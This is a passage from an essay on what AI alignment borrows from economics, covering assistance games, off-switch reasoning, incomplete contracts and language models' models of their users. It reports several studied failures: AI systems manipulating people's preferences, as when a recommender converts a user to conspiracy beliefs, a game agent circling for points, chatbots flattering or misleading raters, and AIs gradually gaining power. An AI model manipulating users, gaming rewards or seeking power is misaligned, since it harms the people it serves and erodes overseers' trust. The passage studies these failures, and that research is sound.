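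- Its designers can let rewards depend on the whole history, so that one θ means "music, or films if manipulated". The machine now seems only to be learning a fixed θ. But all she knows is that she wants music, and the machine still decides which half of the rule applies.

The comparison between 7 and 10 has no firm basis either. Doubling all the rewards for music would not change what a rational person does, but it would turn the 7 into 14, and the machine would then leave her alone. Armstrong suggests that designers might use this freedom to rescale rewards to make the two goals equally rewarding, which would remove the incentive to manipulate. They would need a way to tell a two-part goal from an ordinary one, which the mathematics does not provide.

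One reader replied that CIRL may be unable to represent manipulation, because both players see the state of the world, so it cannot include the private state of mind that manipulation changes. Another asked whether this was a deal breaker, since nobody can expect a machine to work out what an irrational or undecided person wants. Armstrong answered that he considers the problem fundamental. His position is stronger, because the person in his argument may be perfectly rational and decided until the machine acts.

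*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adds the missing possibility that θ can change over time and that the machine's actions can change it. Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan, who also worked on CIRL, co-wrote the paper. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. The first is worth −100 to him but turns him into a believer, and each one after that is worth 100. Over three rounds he gains 100 in total, so a system that maximizes his total satisfaction will convert him.

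Carroll and colleagues compared eight standards for judging what such a system does. Four of them show the range.

| Whose judgment counts | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Converts him if it plans for more than two rounds |
| Bob's at the end | Converts him even if there is only one round |
| Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone, but keeps him a believer if he started as one |
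| Every possible Bob's, each of whom must find the result at least as good as having no system | Does nothing |

Carroll and colleagues concluded that all eight standards either encourage unwelcome influence or make the system too cautious to be useful. Planning less far ahead does not reliably solve the problem. Clickbait, for example, is rewarded immediately, and a system has to look further ahead to count the loss of users' trust. They nonetheless think acceptable compromises are possible, because people are able to help friends whose preferences change.

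*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) explains why manipulation is likely to be common. A system's reward usually depends on what people do, so a system that can easily influence them can often increase its reward by doing so. Advertisers also change what people want, but an economist's theory of demand does not steer shoppers toward the choices it predicts.

### Time to find the mistake

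Economists took decades to correct their model. Allais published his gambles in 1953, and prospect theory appeared in 1979. The early estimates of how much automatic enrollment raises saving lasted about twenty years before Choi and colleagues lowered them. Meanwhile, any company that disliked its default could change it, but a worker could not go back to her thirties and save more.

Developers of AI systems can collect evidence much faster than this, and they can withdraw a faulty version. But their evidence may come from people whom the system has already changed. Carroll and colleagues note that retraining may not help Bob, because once he believes conspiracy theories, he will ask for more of them. Madrian and Shea avoided this problem because they could compare automatically enrolled workers with colleagues hired under the old rule. Developers could make a similar comparison by keeping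 a group of people who do not use the system. If the two groups came to want different things, developers would still have to decide which group's preferences to favor.

### What designers can control

Economists who study a market have to take everyone in it as they are, but designers of an assistance game build one of the two players, the machine. They can therefore choose a machine by how badly it performs when its model of the human is wrong. In the cooking simulations by Malik and colleagues, the robot built for a rational teacher had better best-case performance, while the robot built for someone who made errors and didn't teach had better worst-case performance. A designer who doesn't know which kind of person the robot will help can choose between the two.

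Theory can help with such choices. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* includes a lower bound on the loss from assuming that someone is noisily rational when she is still learning what she likes. Computing power limits the options, however. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac note that a robot can't find the best strategy for a full assistance game quickly enough while it works, so they looked for a shortcut.

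A machine can also ask questions. In a 2015 interview with Harvard's engineering school, *The unintended consequences of rationality*, the computer scientist David Parkes gave the example of buying a home. Buyers find it hard to describe what they want, and a real estate agent learns mostly by showing them properties. An AI system could instead ask a buyer which of two houses they prefer, choose the next pair based on the answer, and stop when it had enough information to search for them. Economists also use surveys to learn about preferences, but they can rarely tailor each question to one person over many months. Parkes added that learning from people's everyday choices assumes that they choose rationally. The same caution applies to their answers, though a machine can test an answer by rewording the question or asking it again later.

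### Machines as rational agents

Parkes had just published a broader argument with Michael Wellman in *Economic reasoning and artificial intelligence* (2015), which describes AI research as an attempt to build a synthetic *homo economicus*, which they call *machina economicus*. They suggest that economists' theories about how to design markets and other rules may suit machines better than people, because machines may come closer to ideal rationality. For instance, a program in a second-price auction can always bid exactly what the item is worth. Parkes did not expect machines to become fully rational, since many problems are too hard for any computer to solve exactly.

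Recent evidence supports part of this view. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave three pairs of gambles to 20 language models and 360 Americans, with varied wording and order. They compared the choices with those of an agent that always maximizes its average winnings. For leading models trained to reason step by step, the correlation with this agent's choices was between 0.86 and 1. For conversational models it was below 0.5, and for people it was 0.14. The figure for people is low partly because the researchers picked gambles on which people tend to depart from this rule. The standard is also narrow, because a rational person who dislikes risk may turn down the gamble with the higher average.

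Whether language models answer rationally depends on the task. In a 2026 working paper, Pietro Bini and colleagues found that advanced models often gave rational answers to questions about beliefs, but that more advanced models answered questions about preferences more like people do. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the results of consistency tests vary with the prompt, model and version.

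A more rational machine helps with only half of the problem in assistance games. The off-switch theorem requires a machine that maximizes expected utility and updates its beliefs correctly, and *machina economicus* would come closer to that. But the theorem also requires a person who decides correctly, and making the machine more rational doesn't improve her decisions. A machine that is better at comparing plans will also be better at finding the plans that its model of her overrates.

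### Two earlier loans from economics

AI researchers have borrowed from economics before, and two cases suggest which kinds of lessons carry over. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares reward functions to employment contracts. Nobody can write a complete contract, one that sets an employee's reward for every action in every circumstance, because people cannot foresee everything and courts cannot check everything. The paper argues that designers cannot write complete reward functions for similar reasons. For example, when OpenAI rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game, the program circled around the targets that gave points and never finished the race.

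One economic result applies almost unchanged to machines. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that rewarding work that is easy to measure can draw effort away from work that is harder to measure. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they may spend less time teaching creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can be better. A self-driving car with a large reward for speed may likewise be worse at letting other drivers merge, so its designers may do better with a smaller reward. The argument assumes only that an agent responds to its rewards, as the car does.

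Other results depend on a conflict of interest. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole showed in 1997 that an employee who expects his boss to overrule him has less reason to investigate, so the boss may gain by staying uninformed. In CIRL the machine and the human share the same reward, so the machine loses nothing when someone who knows better overrules it. Aghion and Tirole's result becomes relevant when designers give the machine a reward that differs from what the human wants, which CIRL assumes does not happen.

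Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw their main lesson from legal scholars, who corrected economists by pointing out that contracts work because courts and customs fill in the gaps. A worker carrying boxes walks around a vase in her path, although her contract does not mention vases, because she knows that people would blame her for breaking it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that machines will have to learn to predict what a community would condemn, which is a different task from learning one person's preferences.

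The other idea borrowed from economics was less successful. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had described a future in which AI systems with goals slightly different from people's gradually gain influence. The economist Robin Hanson interpreted this as a prediction of enormous agency rents, which are the extra earnings, above the minimum needed to hire him, that an agent gets because his employer cannot fully monitor him. Economists have studied such rents in many settings, and Hanson argued that anyone who expects AI to be radically different has to show why.

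Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the economic literature, consulted specialists, and concluded that it offers little evidence either way. In Christiano's scenario, AI systems need only earn ordinary rents, which they later use to gain power, but the models do not cover what agents do with their earnings. The models' results are also sensitive to the details of each setting. Despite a long search, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the employer reasons less well than the agent. Nearly all the models assume that the employer knows every action the agent could take, so they cannot show how likely an AI system is to surprise its designers.

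In the discussion that followed, defenders of the economic models replied that critics can accuse any theory of unrealistic assumptions and fragile conclusions, and that simple models such as supply and demand are useful anyway. This fairly answers a general complaint about economics, but it does not fill the gap that Carlier and Davidson found, because the dispute is about agents more capable than their employers. Holmström and Milgrom's result did not depend on such agents, and it predicts only which way effort will shift. Hanson's argument depended on the size of an effect in a setting that economists had hardly studied.

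### Human models in trained networks

Designers who build an assistance game, as Laidlaw and colleagues did in Minecraft, choose its model of the human. Most current AI systems are neural networks, and nobody writes such a model into them. Training searches for a program that does well on many examples. Many programs could do equally well, but only some would keep track of what a user might want and defer to her when unsure. A developer cannot learn from theorems about assistance games which kind the search has found. Some researchers therefore use the games to analyze how a finished system should treat its users, and look for other ways to train it.

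Developers still use an explicit human model when they train chatbots on people's comparisons between answers, usually assuming that the people are noisily rational. The parallel with economics is close here, because anyone can read the model's formula and propose a better one. Carroll and colleagues add that this training resembles judging a system by what Bob thinks at the end. People rate an answer after reading it, so a chatbot can gain by flattering or misleading them.

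Networks may also develop a model of their users without anyone designing it. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) compressed what a language model infers about a user into 128 numbers, then changed the numbers and put them back into the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, this changed answers about the chosen trait, such as the user's gender, 78 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random changes. Changing the user's apparent intentions also affected whether a model refused a harmful request, even though the request stayed the same. The edits were not very precise, as answers about other traits changed 37 percent of the time.

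Studies that only read a network's internal state are weaker evidence, because a trait may be predictable from the conversation itself, as Garg (2026) points out in *How High Is 0.6?*. Suppose a researcher can predict users' ages from the internal state with a score of 0.60. If the users' words alone give 0.55 and the best possible score is 0.80, the internal state adds only 0.05 of the remaining 0.25. Garg reexamined four well-known studies of this kind, including one on users' demographic traits, and found that some of their claims held up while the text alone largely explained others.

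A human model in an assistance game links a person's goals to her behavior, and knowing a user's age or gender also doesn't provide that link. Researchers can look for it by asking a network to predict choices, as Liu, Geng and colleagues did in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (2025), the study of gambles mentioned earlier. GPT-4o's step-by-step predictions correlated at 0.94 with the rule of taking the higher average payoff, compared with 0.48 for people's actual choices. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys, its answers came closer to what people had done.

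Liu and colleagues compare the networks' tendency to predict almost rational choices to the early economists' belief in rationality. They suggest that the networks may have learned it from books and articles whose editors had removed mistakes in reasoning. Economists stated their assumption openly, though, while Liu and colleagues had to run experiments to find a similar one in the networks. The networks were very probably trained on accounts of Allais's gambles and prospect theory too, but they still predicted that people would choose almost rationally.
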